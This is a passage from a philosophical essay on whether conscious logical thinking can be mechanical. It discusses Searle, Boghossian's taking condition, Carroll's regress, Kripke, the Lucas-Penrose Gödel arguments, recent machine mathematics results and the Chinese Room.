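Searle also argues that inferring is a voluntary act, and that even a Tortoise convinced that the argument is valid might irrationally refuse to draw the conclusion. He calls the space between a person's reasons and her decision "the gap". A voter may think that Bill Clinton would manage the economy well and foreign policy badly, but vote for him because they went to the same college. The voter's reasons did not force the choice, and he made one of them effective by acting on it. A heroin addict whose craving settles what he does has no gap, so Searle places his behaviour outside the scope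 of rationality, which he thinks applies only where a person could also have been irrational.

If the gap were a real break in the causes of thought, it would strongly support the claim that conscious thought is not mechanical. Searle does not claim to have shown that the break is real, and he says that freedom could still be "a massive illusion". *Searle, Chapter One, The Classical Model & Its Weaknesses*, a set of course notes on the book, likewise cautions that the experience of a gap does not guarantee that anything in the brain corresponds to it. A person's reasons may seem to her to leave a decision open even though processes in her brain determine it.

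The gap also fits simple inferences badly. Someone who knows that a match will be cancelled if it rains, and sees that it is raining, usually can't help concluding that the match will be cancelled. By Searle's test, her conclusion would be neither rational nor irrational, which is strange given how good the inference is. Searle could answer that she can still refuse the conclusion, as a man can irrationally refuse to believe that the hand he sees in front of him is there. Perhaps she can, but that ability does not seem to be what makes her inference good.

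### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

If inferring is something a person does, it should differ from one belief merely causing another. To explain the difference, the philosopher Paul Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, considers someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained in the night, concludes that the streets are wet and chooses their shoes accordingly. The inference is quick and takes little attention, but it is also conscious and voluntary. Boghossian holds that the thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. Philosophers call this requirement the taking condition.

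In a later paper, *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) explains why causation is not enough for inference. He imagines a Woody Allen-style depressive who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, goes on to think how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second, and does so because of its content. But the man does not infer the second from the first, because he does not treat his having fun as a reason to believe that there is so much suffering.

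Boghossian also cites a puzzle modelled on G. E. Moore's remark that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it". It seems just as absurd to say "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think they are wet." The taking condition explains the absurdity, because the speaker withdraws the support that her "so" implied. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) argues that philosophers should test theories of inference by whether they can explain this absurdity, rather than by whether they satisfy the taking condition.

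The taking condition threatens to restart Carroll's regress. If taking is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, it looks just like premise C in Carroll's dialogue. Smithies, in *The Rationality of Deductive Inference*, sets out an argument from Boghossian's earlier work that makes the difficulty precise. Suppose a thinker knows that every inference by modus ponens is valid. To use this knowledge, she has to recognise that the inference in front of her has that form and conclude that it is valid. But drawing that conclusion is itself an inference, and her knowledge was supposed to explain how she could make one.

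Boghossian used to think such regresses could not be overcome, but in the later paper he answers them. He says that in simple cases a thinker has a vivid intellectual impression that her premises support her conclusion, so she does not infer that they do. She also needs no inference to move from this impression to the conclusion. He compares her to a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This general intention guides every stroke, and the player never has to reason that the ball is on his left and that he should therefore hit a backhand.

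The comparison answers the regress, but it doesn't favour people over machines, because a conditional instruction in a program also governs each new case without a further inference. Boghossian says that the player's intention controls the player's behaviour *rationally*, so he needs an account of rational control that excludes the program.

There are other ways to stop the regress. *Inference without Regress* makes taking a matter of understanding. Someone who understands the premises and the conclusion well enough recognises that the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. She thereby sees the conclusion as something that must be true, and so believes it. Another option is to make taking part of the inference. A thinker would then commit herself to the premises' support for the conclusion in drawing it, and no earlier belief would have to be connected to the conclusion.

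Wright (2012) blames the taking condition for the regress and would give it up. He agrees with Boghossian that if we keep the condition, we cannot escape the regress by supposing that the process runs below the level of the person. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think people gain by inference, and that we can understand inference without it.

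### Whether taking has to be conscious

People working through a proof sometimes think explicitly that a line follows. Someone who concludes from the rain that the streets are wet usually doesn't, but Boghossian says they tacitly take the rain to support this conclusion. He compares this to someone who learned explicit rules for unlocking an iPhone and now unlocks it while thinking about something else. The rules still guide her, and if the phone fails to respond, she tries to recall them. Similarly, "so" is always appropriate before a conclusion, however quickly someone reached it.

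If Boghossian is right, people often make everyday inferences without consciously grasping that the conclusion follows, though they are aware of the premises and the conclusion. Defining logical thinking as this conscious grasp then does little to support the non-mechanical argument, because the definition excludes most of what people ordinarily call reasoning.

Bill Brewer, whom Smithies quotes, thinks inference requires more. He holds that someone who follows a valid argument with understanding has some appreciation of why she is right to believe its conclusion. "I am not just a machine which runs along those rails," he writes. Without this appreciation, her beliefs would come to her as a series of hunches, and from her point of view they would be true only by luck. Smithies is sympathetic and thinks this appreciation is conscious, but he complains that Brewer says little about what it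 consists in.

Smithies appeals to Michael Dummett's distinction between checking a proof and understanding it. A reader may verify that every line follows from earlier lines by a listed rule, and so be convinced that the proof is correct, while understanding very little of it. The distinction is real, but a reader who only checks the proof and one who understands it are both conscious, and both may be conscious of every line. The first reader's lack of understanding therefore cannot be a lack of consciousness of the steps.

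Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, outlines an unreflective kind of taking, drawing on philosophical work on rational dispositions and on experiments about reasoning. He thinks that other animals make inferences too. Boghossian disagrees, and one of his cases is the piping plover, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest but stops doing so for an animal it has learned is harmless. He doubts that the bird could have done otherwise in the way that inference requires. Experiments on whether people can deduce without awareness also bear on this dispute.

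### Language models and the taking condition

Boghossian excludes machines because he is interested in a kind of inference for which a thinker can be blamed if they reason badly, and nobody blames a calculator. At most we blame the people who designed, built or used it. That is a fair account of present practice, but Boghossian openly stipulates this notion of inference, and someone who asks whether a computer thinks logically may not be asking whether it deserves blame.

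*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) considers how the taking condition would apply to large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Because taking sounds psychologically sophisticated, it seems especially pressing to say what it involves. The paper separates whether something is an inference from whether it is a good one. It asks whether someone who takes a bad reason to support her belief is still taking, and notes that on Boghossian's view a bad inference is still an inference. If so, a model's logical mistakes do not by themselves show that it never infers. The paper also cites Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who think that taking is explicit only in an especially rich kind of inference. Their standard would be easier for a model to meet than Boghossian's.

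Some recent models write out a long series of steps before they answer. Many researchers have tested whether these steps are faithful to the computation that produces the answer. *"Reasoning" models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, an abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, says that this work has mostly treated faithfulness as a pattern of inputs and outputs. It adds that there has been little attempt to define reasoning or to distinguish rational inference from other ways of reaching a decision.

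Carroll's dialogue suggests why a model's written steps cannot settle whether it inferred its conclusion. A model that writes "this follows from the two lines above" has added another line, as Achilles does in his notebook, and whether it inferred anything depends on how it got from those lines to the next. The word "so" is also weaker evidence of inference in a model than in a person, since a model might write it only because people usually write it at that point. Changing an earlier line and checking whether the conclusion changes to match would be a good test of whether the steps are form-driven. But a model could pass that test without taking the earlier lines to support the conclusion, at least if taking requires understanding.

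### Why a machine escapes the regress

We can put the simple prover in the Tortoise's position. Its list contains P and P → Q, but the programmer has deleted the procedure for modus ponens. She adds a formula to the effect that if P and P → Q are both true, so is Q, and then another that if all three of these are true, so is Q. She could continue to a thousand and one formulas, and the machine would display nothing new. If she deletes her additions and restores the procedure, the machine derives Q from the original two formulas.

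The procedure is also a set of instructions stored in memory, but the regress does not return, because engineers build a processor so that the bits of an instruction cause a particular operation. The processor needs no further instruction to carry out the first. If each instruction needed another specifying how to carry it out, no program would ever run.

Carroll's regress counts against the theory that inference consists only of stated rules, but not against mechanism. It therefore doesn't show that computers cannot think logically. One might argue that it does, because Carroll shows that inferring is more than accepting instructions, and a computer only follows instructions. But accepting an instruction as one more statement is different from having a structure that carries it out. The prover has a disposition to draw the conclusion. Harman grants that the Tortoise lacks this disposition,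 or readiness, and points out that the lack has nothing special to do with logic.

Platonic Realms says that formal logic escapes the regress by turning rules of inference into rules for moving uninterpreted symbols, but that its conclusions lose their meaning as a result. But a rule about shapes does nothing until someone or something applies it, and the Tortoise could write down such a rule and still refuse to apply it. A person who reasons about real triangles escapes the regress just as a machine does, because both take the step from premises to conclusion, and the person does not have to give up meaning.

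Smithies finds it intuitive that a machine could transform symbols soundly and still be incapable of genuine deductive inference. He may be right, but his reason, that the machine might not understand its symbols, does not come from Carroll's regress.

### What will happen and what would be correct

Another objection is that even if the machine makes the transition, we still have to explain what makes it correct. This objection goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. After 1,000 he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. His teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil can also interpret the explanation in his own way. Wittgenstein concludes, much as Ryle does, that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation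 of it. This grasp shows in what people count as obeying the rule or going against it.

Wittgenstein answers that people who say a machine's construction settles how it will continue are picturing an ideal machine and forgetting that real parts can bend, break or melt. When a part bends, the mechanism still determines what happens next, but we call the result wrong.

The American philosopher Saul Kripke developed the objection in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, she should have answered 5. All her past answers fit both operations, so the sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125 correct.

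She might say she was always disposed to answer 125. Kripke objects that a disposition determines what she would say, whereas the sceptic asked what she should say. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If a man regularly forgets to carry, we say he adds badly. But if what he means were the same as what he is disposed to do, he would be correctly calculating something else.

The same problem arises for the prover. Suppose one of its circuits makes it display P instead of Q whenever a formula has more than a thousand characters. We could describe it as a modus ponens machine with a fault, or as a perfect machine for an odd rule that agrees with modus ponens on shorter formulas. Its physical behaviour fits both descriptions. Engineers would report a fault because they know what they meant to build, and Kripke similarly held that what counts as a malfunction depends on the designer's intentions.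 The counterfactuals that distinguish the prover from Searle's wall do not determine which of the prover's responses would be errors.

This is a serious difficulty for the hosting view if logical thinking must be judged by the thinker's own standard. But Kripke's puzzle was about a person, whose neurons also determine what she will say without determining what she ought to say. Consciousness does not obviously help. Kripke considered whether meaning addition by "plus" might be a distinctive experience, and replied that she could no more learn how to answer a new problem from such an experience than from a headache.

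The solution he found in Wittgenstein appeals to a community. Other people say she means plus as long as her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct her when she goes wrong. Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, appealed to evolutionary history. Natural selection made pumping blood the function of the heart, so a heart that stops is failing even though nobody designed it. Neither account makes consciousness the source of the standard. People also correct machines, and train some by keeping the changes that improve the results. The open question is whether a machine treated this way would be guided by the standard or merely conform to it.

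## The Gödel argument that conscious thought is not mechanical

The non-mechanical argument still needs a reason to believe that consciously grasping that a conclusion follows never consists in taking fixed steps. Roger Penrose thinks mathematics supplies one, in a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas used the same theorem against mechanism about thirty years before Penrose did.

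### A true sentence that a system cannot prove

Let F be a formal system that includes arithmetic and is consistent, which means it never proves both a formula and its negation. Gödel showed how to write, in F's notation, a true sentence that F cannot prove. Logicians call it F's Gödel sentence, or G.

F's formulas are about numbers, but G has to be about F's proofs. Gödel solved this by giving every formula and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores letters as numbers. Checking whether a given number codes a proof of a given formula is then a calculation, which a formula of arithmetic can describe.

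G also has to be about itself. We can start with a formula that has a blank in it: "Filling the blank in formula number ___ with that formula's own number gives a sentence that F cannot prove." If this is formula number 500 (actual formula numbers are much larger), we write 500 in the blank and call the resulting sentence G. G is about the sentence we get by filling the blank in formula 500 with 500. That sentence is G itself, so G means that F cannot prove G.

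Suppose that F proved G. The proof would have a code number, and a calculation in F would show that this number codes a proof of G. F would therefore also prove that G has a proof. But G means that G has no proof in F, so F would have proved both G and its negation. A consistent system cannot do that, so F does not prove G. G is therefore true, since it means only that F does not prove it.

### Lucas's challenge to the mechanist

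Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded that nobody can explain minds as machines. His argument has four steps:

1. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a fixed stock of operations and starting assumptions. We could write these down as the rules and starting formulas of a formal system, and anything the machine can produce as true would be a theorem of that system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
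3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the machine cannot do everything a mind can do. The same goes for every other machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

An engineer might respond by giving the machine G as an extra starting formula. Lucas replies that this creates a different machine, with its own Gödel sentence. The engineer could then build in a procedure that adds each new Gödel sentence automatically. But some finite rule must generate these additions, and Lucas says that a person can take the rule into account and find a sentence that even the improved machine cannot prove.

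Alan Turing had objected that a person who outdoes one machine has won only a petty triumph, since nobody could triumph over all machines at once. Lucas replies that he doesn't need to, because he sees the dispute as a game in which the mechanist specifies a machine and Lucas then looks for something it cannot do. He doesn't mind if the truth the machine cannot prove is trivial, because he is asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is better. He accepts that engineers could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mental behaviour, and denies only that a single machine could simulate all of it.

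Lucas thinks consciousness accounts for the difference between minds and machines. He argues that a machine can take its own performance into account only if someone adds a part for the purpose, which makes it a different machine. A conscious being, he says, can reflect on itself and criticise what it does without any extra part.

### The missing premise

Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, G is true. In standard logic an inconsistent system proves every formula, so if F were inconsistent it would prove G, and G would be false. To assert G unconditionally, a person must therefore also know that F is consistent.

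Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that F can also prove the conditional "if F is consistent, then G". Gödel's reasoning is about code numbers, and F can carry it out. If F could also prove that it is consistent, it could derive G by modus ponens. But a consistent F cannot prove G, so it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. F can apply modus ponens but lacks a premise, unlike Lewis Carroll's Tortoise, which had every premise it needed and did not draw the conclusion.

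A person who claims to do better than F needs a reason to accept this premise, and sometimes she has one. Mathematicians have good reasons to think that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, and they can turn some of these reasons into a proof in a stronger system. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, describes a series of such systems. Second-order arithmetic proves the consistency of ordinary arithmetic but not its own, third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on. A computer can also work in the stronger systems, so moving to them gives people no advantage.

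In other cases nobody knows whether the system is consistent. Koellner's example is ordinary arithmetic with one extra starting formula, the Riemann Hypothesis. This is an unsolved conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, and the Clay Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. If the hypothesis is false, ordinary arithmetic can prove that it is, so the enlarged system contradicts itself. If the hypothesis is true, all the starting formulas are true and no contradiction can arise. The enlarged system is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true, so anyone who could simply see that the system's Gödel sentence was true would have settled the Riemann Hypothesis.

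The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had criticised an earlier Gödelian argument in 1960. In a review of Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*, Putnam (1995) imagines a program that simulates the brain of an ideal mathematician, with code that might fill a volume the size of the New York telephone book. The program could generate exactly the rules of proof that mathematicians explicitly rely on, and mathematicians could know that each of those rules is sound, yet nobody who read the code could tell that the program does this. Mathematicians could prove that the program's Gödel sentence is true if the program is consistent, but neither they nor the program could prove the sentence itself.

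Lucas saw that his argument required knowing that the machine was consistent. He answers that people may reasonably assert their own consistency on informal grounds, because they withdraw contradictions when they notice them and must assume they are consistent if thought is to be possible at all. Even if Lucas is right about this, he faces Putnam's objection that he has confused two very different statements. One is the everyday claim that mathematicians' methods are consistent. The other is an extremely complicated claim about numbers, perhaps that a certain function never takes the value zero, which comes from applying Gödel's theorem to a formal version of those methods. A mathematician could be sure of the everyday claim without recognizing the formal version as a description of her own methods.

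### People who make mistakes

Mathematicians contradict themselves, which suggests another reply for the mechanist. Lucas reports that Putnam proposed, in conversation, that human beings are inconsistent machines. Lucas objects that an inconsistent system can prove any statement, whereas people will not assert just anything. He compares their contradictions to a machine's occasional malfunctions, and thinks that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still have a Gödel sentence.

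Putnam later disagreed about self-correcting machines. He says that simulating mathematicians who sometimes change their minds would require a program that can retract statements, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs. The theorem covers statements that a program can list one after another without retracting any. If a program can retract statements, we may never be able to tell which ones it will keep, and there may be no other program that lists only those. Putnam seems to be right, so Penrose does better to set actual mathematicians aside, as he does, and ask what an ideal one could prove in principle.

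### An algorithm that nobody could trust

Penrose is more cautious than Lucas. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he first argues that mathematicians do not use any algorithm that they could know to be sound. If they could know that an algorithm was sound, they would also know that its Gödel sentence was true, and the algorithm could not produce that sentence. Chalmers accepts this conclusion, and Putnam thinks it follows from reasonable assumptions. But it still allows that mathematicians use a sound algorithm that they cannot know to be sound.

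Penrose considers this very unlikely. He argues that if our reasoning came from axioms and rules of inference, we could see that each axiom was true, and that it is hard to believe we rely on rules that look dubious to us. Chalmers objects that the algorithm may not consist of axioms and rules in any ordinary sense. It might be a simulation of a whole brain that processes a statement and outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert such a program into an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but one of those rules may be about as complicated as the original program. Putnam makes the same point with a rule to run the program in the telephone book and write down whatever it outputs. Nobody would find that rule obviously valid, but that is no reason to think it unsound.

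Penrose (1996) answered his critics by conceding that such an algorithm is logically possible but arguing that it is far-fetched. It would have to deal correctly with subtle questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and such questions made no difference to our remote ancestors' survival. He argues that natural selection is more likely to have favoured a general, non-computational quality of understanding. But selection could also have favoured a general, computational ability to learn. Penrose thinks he can rule this out, because if we knew the learning procedure we could work out the formal system it leads to. Putnam's objection applies again, since we might be able to write the system down without understanding it well enough to know that it was sound.

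### Supposing that I am the machine

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that does not require anyone to inspect the algorithm. Chalmers complained that Penrose had buried it so deeply that most commentators missed it. In outline, a mathematician reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of proof open to me. For short, "I am F".
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. If I add the true statement "I am F" to F, I get a larger system, F′, which must also be sound.
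3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that this sentence is true, using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F. F′ contains both, so it should have been able to do the same.
5. That is a contradiction, so I am not F, whichever system F is.

The mathematician infers from her confidence in her own methods that F is sound. She never has to check F, so the size of the telephone book makes no difference.

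Chalmers thinks that this confidence causes the contradiction. He argues that anyone who is unshakeably certain of her own consistency will contradict herself, whether or not she is a computer. Let H be the sentence "I do not believe H". If she believed H, she would notice that she believed it. She would also believe that she did not, since that is what H means, and her beliefs would be inconsistent. She is certain that they are consistent, so she concludes that she does not believe H. But that conclusion is H itself, so she now believes H, and her beliefs are inconsistent.

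The proof assumes that she can do arithmetic, which she needs to construct H. It also assumes that she can apply modus ponens, knows that she can, and knows what she believes. It does not assume that a program produces her beliefs. Chalmers concludes that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption, and that our reasoning may well be sound but we cannot be unshakeably certain that it is.

Penrose replied that self-trust is harmless if it is restricted to statements that a particular computation will never stop. Gödel sentences are of this kind. We could program a computer to go through all the numbers looking for the code of a proof of G, and G is true if the search never ends. H is about belief, so it falls outside the restriction. Penrose imagines a believer that is right about every statement of this kind and asserts nothing else. It can trust its own assertions without contradiction.

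The example shows that self-trust need not be contradictory, but it doesn't defend the whole argument, which also uses statements about truth and about what "I" can prove. According to Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, the argument needs a notion of truth that applies even to statements about truth, and a similarly unrestricted notion of provability. Unrestricted truth makes "This sentence is false" paradoxical. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that the argument can't be formalised straightforwardly in any consistent theory. It does find a reasonable theory in which Penrose's overall strategy succeeds, but judges the resulting argument implausible because it relies on a pathological feature.

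### Gödel's own conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, which Koellner quotes at length, Gödel claimed less than Lucas or Penrose. He said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve, or both.

The proof starts from the assumption that an ideal human mind can prove exactly what some machine can prove. The mind proves only truths, so the machine is consistent and cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, which is true. The mind cannot prove that sentence either, and it cannot prove the negation because the negation is false. The machine's Gödel sentence is therefore a problem that even an ideal human mind could never solve.

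Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines and that human reason can reach every mathematical truth, but he did not think he had proved it. He recognised that the mind might be a machine "unable to completely understand its own functioning", and he remarked that the mind could mistake this inability for inexhaustibility. That would explain why Lucas feels that the mind can always outdo a machine. He can go beyond any system simple enough for him to understand, but the system that describes him would be too complex for that.

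Koellner tests the argument by making very generous assumptions about the ideal mind. It knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. It can apply modus ponens to anything it knows, it is never wrong, and whenever it knows something it knows that it knows it. Together with standard principles of arithmetic and truth, these assumptions are enough to prove both Gödel's "either … or" and William Reinhardt's result that the ideal mind cannot know of any particular machine that the two are equivalent.

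But Reinhardt also proved that the assumptions are consistent with the ideal mind being equivalent to a machine. Timothy Carlson proved that they are consistent even with the mind knowing this, though it cannot know which machine it is equivalent to. In the same way, someone can know that one of the tickets in a raffle will win without knowing which one. Koellner suspects that this distinction has misled people into thinking they had a proof. Lucas needs to show that no such machine exists, but at most it follows that we could not identify it.

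These results show that nobody can complete Lucas's argument from these assumptions, which seem to include everything he and Penrose rely on in their earlier arguments. They do not show that the mind is a machine, and Koellner is sceptical about the idealised terms of the whole debate.

### Whether consciousness would be the reason

Even if someone found a successful version of the argument, it would show only that no program produces exactly the mathematics that an ideal human mind can prove. It would leave open what gives the mind that ability.

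Penrose thinks conscious understanding is the part of mathematical thought that is not mechanical. He says that mathematicians measure their errors against an ideal standard of proof, and that they seem to need their conscious minds to relate to it. Since he also thinks that conscious minds are part of the physical world, he looks for a physical process that no computer could simulate. He suggests an effect of quantum gravity in microtubules, tiny tubes of protein inside cells. Chalmers asks why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to consciousness any more than computation does. He thinks Penrose has conflated what it takes to simulate the brain's activity, what it takes to produce awareness, and what it takes to explain awareness. The Gödelian argument bears at most on whether the brain's activity can be simulated.

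Penrose imagines a believer that can tell whether any given computation will stop. Turing proved that no program can do this. But nothing in Penrose's description suggests that the believer is conscious, and he doesn't need to assume that it is. He also accepts that Gödel's method extends to many non-computational systems, so adding a non-computational ingredient to the brain would not be enough to explain how a mind escapes the method.

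Even if the Gödel argument succeeded, it would also be too narrow to support the non-mechanical argument, whose revised premise 2 covers every case in which someone consciously grasps that a conclusion follows. The traveller at the station grasps that she has missed the last train, and a program can draw that conclusion from the same premises. Her grasp might still consist in fixed steps even if people had one mathematical ability that no program could match. Having a Gödel sentence also does not prevent a proving program from reasoning about other things, just as being unable to solve one kind of problem does not prevent a person from thinking logically about others.

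### Machine mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Computers have become much better at mathematics. In July 2025 OpenAI said that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*, the model scored 35 out of 42 points in an internal test in which three former medallists marked its proofs. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that such problems were too difficult for AI to solve in real time.

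In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question in research mathematics about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for almost ninety years. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company says it began testing models on more open problems after its existing mathematics benchmarks became too easy to measure further progress.

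On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that many of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, adds that a single agent produced nearly all of them from a single prompt, whereas a large swarm of agents worked on Navier–Stokes.

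The day after the release, there was still little outside confirmation of the results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that mathematicians had not confirmed the best-known claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. An independent panel of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI had not endorsed the results either. That same day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof. It also revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), which reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version.

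Anyone with the files can rerun the check on the Lean versions, so verifying them does not require trusting OpenAI or its model. The checker works on form alone, like the simple prover, and it would have caught a sign error. It cannot establish whether the formal statement expresses the conjecture that mathematicians cared about, or whether the result is new. Techno-Science makes a similar point about novelty and importance.

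These results are strong evidence against claims about what machines cannot do in practice. Tao's judgement about Olympiad problems held for only about a month. The results also weaken Penrose's argument from evolution a little. OpenAI said that its Olympiad model was a general reasoning model that had not been trained specially for the competition, so a computational process can apparently acquire advanced mathematical skill through broader training. But Penrose was discussing an algorithm that would never be wrong and could prove everything that people could in principle prove, and a model that makes sign errors is not such an algorithm.

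Lucas's argument concerns limits in principle, so no number of solved problems can refute it. He expected machines to outdo people in nearly every respect and claimed only that each would miss something. Earlier failures by computers did not support him either, since a better program might solve the same problems. One of OpenAI's manuscripts claims a weakened form of the Riemann Hypothesis. If a model went on to prove the full hypothesis, we would learn that Koellner's enlarged arithmetic is consistent and that its Gödel sentence is true. But if a consistent formal system could capture the model's own output, that system would have a Gödel sentence too. A person could see that this sentence was true only by knowing that a program even less readable than Putnam's telephone book was consistent.

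## The Chinese Room and following rules without understanding

A program can prove theorems whether or not its symbols mean anything to it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) argued that the same is true of every program, even one that could converse perfectly in Chinese. He was attacking a view he called strong AI, which holds that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

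### Searle in the room

Searle's example was a set of programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. In another, he is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip. Neither story mentions whether he ate the hamburger, but readers will say that he didn't in the first and did in the second, because they know how people behave in restaurants. Schank's programs gave the same answers by using a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

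Searle then imagines doing the program's work himself. He knows no Chinese, and he is not sure he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. Someone has locked him in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which specify the Chinese symbols he should hand back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the English rules the program and the symbols he hands back answers, but he knows none of this.

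In time Searle's Chinese answers become as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way, and someone who reads both sets of answers will find them equally good. But Searle understands the English stories, and he thinks it obvious that he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese ones. When he handles the Chinese, he has everything Schank's computer has, so he concludes that the computer doesn't understand its stories either.

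Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understands French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he thinks some things clearly understand nothing, including his car, his adding machine and Schank's computer. When people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, he thinks they are only extending their own purposes to their tools. Schank later became more cautious, and by 2015, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that no computer can "understand when you tell it something".

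### From syntax to semantics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument as a reductio, which refutes a view by deriving something false from it:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

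The story of the room supports premise 2. The most common answer, the systems reply, is that Searle is only part of the system that runs the program.

Searle later gave a more general argument that does not mention a room. It appears in *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter he published in 1984, and in a 1990 version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* sets out:

1. Programs are formal, or syntactic.
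2. Minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

Searle says premise 1 is true because a programmer specifies each step by the shapes of symbols, which is why the same program can run on many kinds of hardware. He says premise 2 is true because thoughts and wishes are about something, such as Kansas City or a cold beer. Premise 3 is controversial. In *Can Computers Think?*, Searle calls it a simple logical truth and uses the room only as a reminder of what we already knew, but most readers treat the room as his evidence for it. If it is evidence, it is rather weak, because the example describes one man who fails to learn Chinese, and premise 3 is about every possible arrangement of symbols.

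The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that David Chalmers parodied the argument. In his parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake, which is absurd. A recipe in a book is only marks on paper, but a cook who follows it uses flour, butter and an oven. Similarly, a program on a shelf does nothing, but a computer running it is a complex physical system whose states cause one another. Premise 1 is true of the program on the shelf, but it doesn't follow that the running machine has only syntax.

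Searle could reply that recipes, unlike programs, name their ingredients. A cook who replaced the flour with sawdust would not get a cake, but a program can run on almost anything. Searle mentions that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum showed how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and some small stones. The question is whether understanding depends on what a system is made of or only on how its parts are organised. Sorting a list depends only on organisation, because any machine that runs a sorting program really sorts the list. Making milk depends on chemistry, and Searle points out that nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk. He thinks understanding is like making milk, and Chalmers thinks it is more like sorting. The parody shows only that premise 1 does not settle which of them is right.

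### Only a machine could think

Searle regards the brain as a machine and wrote that "only a machine could think", although people sometimes take him to have argued that no machine can. He expects that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think. In *Can Computers Think?* he adds that Martians might have minds even if their heads contained only green slime, provided the slime could cause mental states as the brain does. He also accepts that a digital computer can think, because he believes we can describe a brain as running any number of programs. He denies only that anything could understand *solely* because it runs the right program.

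Searle does not think that simulating a brain is enough to produce understanding. He imagines a program that copies every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, then replaces the computer with a man who turns taps in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, the junction between two neurons. The system gives correct answers in Chinese, but Searle thinks neither the man nor the pipes understand the language. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not their power to produce understanding. He does not explain what this power is, and treats it as a matter for biology.

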